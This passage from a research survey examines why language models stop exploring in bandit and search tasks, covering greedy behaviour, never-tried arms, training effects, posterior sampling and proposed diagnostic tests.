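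| Learner | Suffix failures | Rounds choosing the arm that looks best |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| Greedy learner | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt with a raw list of results | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, prompt with each button's average | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, prompt with averages, a hint to explore and a request to reason | 0% | 69% |

When the prompt listed the averages but was otherwise unchanged, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like a greedy learner. With the raw list, it failed about as often, but in nearly half of the rounds it chose a button that didn't look best. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore rejected greedy choice as a general explanation. Some other prompts caused the opposite failure: GPT-4 pressed all five buttons about equally often throughout.

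A suffix failure in a short run isn't necessarily permanent. In the earlier two-model bandit, an RBMLE learner could avoid the better arm until about round 207, which would count as a suffix failure in a 100-round test. Such a delay is a less likely explanation for GPT-4 with the simplest prompt, because more than 60% of 20 runs had suffix failures even over 500 rounds.

### Arms that a model never tries

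The greedy learners in earlier sections usually try every arm once, but language models often skip some. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models, from 2024, on 64 bandits with ten arms and 50 rounds each. With written reasoning, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of the arms on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. Without it, all three tried only 25%. The models rarely tried a new arm after the first ten rounds.

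Schmied and colleagues ran separate tests to find the cause. They gave the models a history of random choices and repeated the last action in it up to 100 times. The smallest model then chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest did so only 14% of the time and tended to pick the action with the highest average reward. Models from the same family can therefore stop exploring for different reasons.

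In another test, the largest model had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. It correctly identified the highest-scoring arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. These two choices differ only when an untried arm has the highest score, so the model often did not try a new arm even after calculating that it scored highest.

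A model's prior beliefs can also stop it from exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. When the arms were named with random strings, Qwen3-32B's regret was 16% of the maximum possible, about the same as UCB's. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret was 79%. In one version of the task, OLMo-3.1-32B chose the worst arm essentially every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a newer model, usually did about as well as UCB, but its regret reached 56% in one condition with misleading names.

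A learner that trusts these names expects the other arms to give rewards below 25, so it never tries them. Its false belief comes from a name instead of an unlucky result, but like a decoy, it lasts because the learner never collects the data that would correct it.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which made the models explore much more even though the differences between the arms stayed the same. A learner that estimated the reward of an untried arm at about zero would behave this way, since it would stay with an arm that gives 25 but leave one that gives −75. Austin and colleagues attribute the effect to the usual scale of rewards in the models' training data, but they didn't measure the models' reward estimates for untried arms.

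### What training changes

Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model by reinforcement learning on bandit rewards. Its regret fell, and the share of arms it tried rose by 12 percentage points after an initial decline. Adding a bonus for untried arms during training raised that share from 50% to 70%. Making models try every arm at the start helped most and brought the largest model close to UCB. But a greedy learner also tries every arm at the start and can still get stuck on a worse one.

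In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025, a different group from the previous section's Chen and colleagues) found that training can increase both reward and suffix failures. They trained Qwen 2.5 models, from 2024, on five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds, then tested them on 64 runs of 300 rounds each. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with suffix failures counted from round 150.

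| Learner | Average reward | Rounds choosing the arm that looks best | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Greedy learner | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |

The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, but it also kept choosing poor ones. Each trained version abandoned the best arm in three to six of 64 runs, and UCB did so in three. These results suggest that training introduced the failure, but the counts are too small to show which training method is worst.

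The model rewarded for matching UCB shows how the failure can arise. In 98% of its explanations it used a rule of its own, which gives an arm with average reward m after n pulls the score

m + C√(ln(n + 1)/n).

Its teacher, UCB, used ln t in place of ln(n + 1), where t is the number of rounds so far, so UCB's bonus grows while an arm goes unused and the learned bonus stays fixed. Suppose C is 0.5, one arm gave a reward of −0.5 on its only pull, and another averages 0.5. Under the learned rule, the first arm's score stays at −0.08, so the learner never returns to it. UCB would return at about round 125. Reward biasing with a constant weight fails for the same reason as the learned rule.

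Chen and colleagues trace this rule to the behavior of the teacher, UCB. It picked the arm that looked best in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so the model could earn most of its training reward without learning when to explore. The model sometimes departed from the rule, and when it did, it chose the arm that looked best more than 86% of the time.

### Locking onto one colleague

The same problem can arise when one agent delegates work to others. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model send each arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers, which answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 30 runs of 50 rounds.

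UCB usually favored the better peer but kept testing the other. The language models tended to send nearly all the questions to one peer, in many runs the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models in some settings, but it also often settled on one peer.

Greedy selection probably doesn't explain all of this. When the success rates were 0.1 and 0.5, Qwen frequently gave almost every question to the worse peer. A greedy learner that tried each peer once would favor the worse peer this heavily in only about one run in eight. Choi and colleagues suggest that Qwen overreacts to early results, but habit or a preference for the first name on the list could produce the same pattern.

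A further test set the peers' success rates to 0.6 and 0.4. In 50% of runs, Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds, the same rate as choosing a peer at random and never switching. A greedy learner would do so in a little under 30% of runs. Giving Qwen the UCB formula lowered its rate to 23.3%, and giving it the calculated scores lowered it to zero. Qwen could therefore act on exploration scores calculated for it, unlike the Gemma model, which ignored the scores it had calculated itself.

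### Posterior sampling with a language model

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses language models to carry out posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to Markov decision processes, rather than relying on a model to explore by itself. One model keeps a written summary of what the agent has learned and how uncertain that is. A second draws a plausible guess about the environment from the summary, and a third acts as if the guess were true.

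They tested this method with GPT-4o on the five-armed problem from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The results depended on the second model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is. At temperatures up to 1, its guesses often favored the arm with the most successes so far, so many runs were nearly greedy. At 1.2, the method had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. So an agent can keep a sound record of its uncertainty and still act like a certainty-equivalent learner if its guesses hardly vary.

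Arumugam and Griffiths also used a small river with three positions, where swimming downstream from the start gives a reward of 0.005 and reaching the far end upstream gives a reward of 1. Each attempt to swim upstream succeeds 35% of the time. An agent that read its full history settled for the small reward in 60% of runs. GPT-4o had trouble keeping track of its beliefs when used for posterior sampling, but with the more capable o1-mini the method did about as well as the standard algorithm. On a larger river, even o1-mini had trouble planning.

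### Newer models on search problems

Bandit tests that count suffix failures in models released since July 2026 are hard to find. The closest evidence is in *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026. The models searched among 160,000 candidates with a budget of 60 noisy measurements. Only the quality of the final pick counted, so repeating a measurement earned no reward in itself.

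On an artificial problem, 24% to 38% of the measurements made by simple scripted strategies were repeats. The share was 75% to 94% for Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five models ended with a worse pick than the simplest script did. On a problem built from real protein data, only 19% of GPT-6.1 Sol's measurements were repeats, and its average pick was slightly better than the best script's, though the lead is uncertain.

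The three models that repeated candidates most seem to have had trouble generating new ones. On the protein problem, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per run. A list of untried candidates cut the repetition sharply, but on the artificial problem a summary of past results changed it by at most five percentage points. Even when measurements were exact and repeats could add no information, these models used half to nearly all of their budget on repeats, which a low estimate for the untried candidates can't explain.

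Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) give another possible cause in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They conclude that the models they tested try to explore but have difficulty moving beyond the examples in the prompt. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, seven search problems from chemistry and biology. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning, but their stated intention to explore was unrelated to how new their choices were. They chose candidates closer to those already in the prompt than a purely greedy statistical method did. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration.

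### Telling the mechanisms apart

A certainty-equivalent learner avoids an arm because its estimate for that arm is too low. A model that copies frequent actions avoids the arm because it seldom appears in the history. A model with a short horizon may account for the value of information but act as if few rounds remain to use it. All three mechanisms can cause suffix failures, but changing the prompt should affect each one differently.

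| Change to the prompt | Certainty equivalence | Copying | Short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the abandoned arm's few poor results with good ones | Returns to it | Stays away | Returns to it |
| Repeat a poor arm's results many times, keeping its average the same | Little change | Chooses the poor arm | Little change |
| State that many more rounds remain | No change | No change | Explores more |

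The repetition test by Schmied and colleagues resembles the second row, and it gave different results for the smallest and largest Gemma models. A real model may combine these mechanisms.

In a separate copy of the conversation, researchers could also ask a stuck model for the abandoned arm's average reward, its confidence in that estimate, and the average reward the best strategy would earn. If GPT-4 is stuck on an inferior button in the five-armed problem and is certainty-equivalent, it should estimate the best possible average reward at about 0.4, when the true value is 0.6. This is the one-sided bias that Kumar and Becker described. A model that merely copies might answer that another button is better and still not press it.

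A low estimate for the abandoned arm wouldn't be enough to show that a language model stops exploring in the same way as a certainty-equivalent learner. The arm's record in a stuck run is usually poor, so an ideal learner would also give a low estimate. Researchers would need to show that the model's choice changes when its estimate does. None of the bandit studies above asked a stuck model these questions.

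Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, made a similar comparison in a small maze. They estimated the beliefs of gpt-oss-20b from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best action under those beliefs. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned.

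Okcu and colleagues also found that a model's answers can mislead about what it will do. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Editing the internal activity from which they could read the model's beliefs gave them only limited control over its actions, while changing its written reasoning had a much stronger effect. A test of a stuck bandit player should therefore change the evidence in the prompt and observe what the model does next, as well as ask for its estimates.
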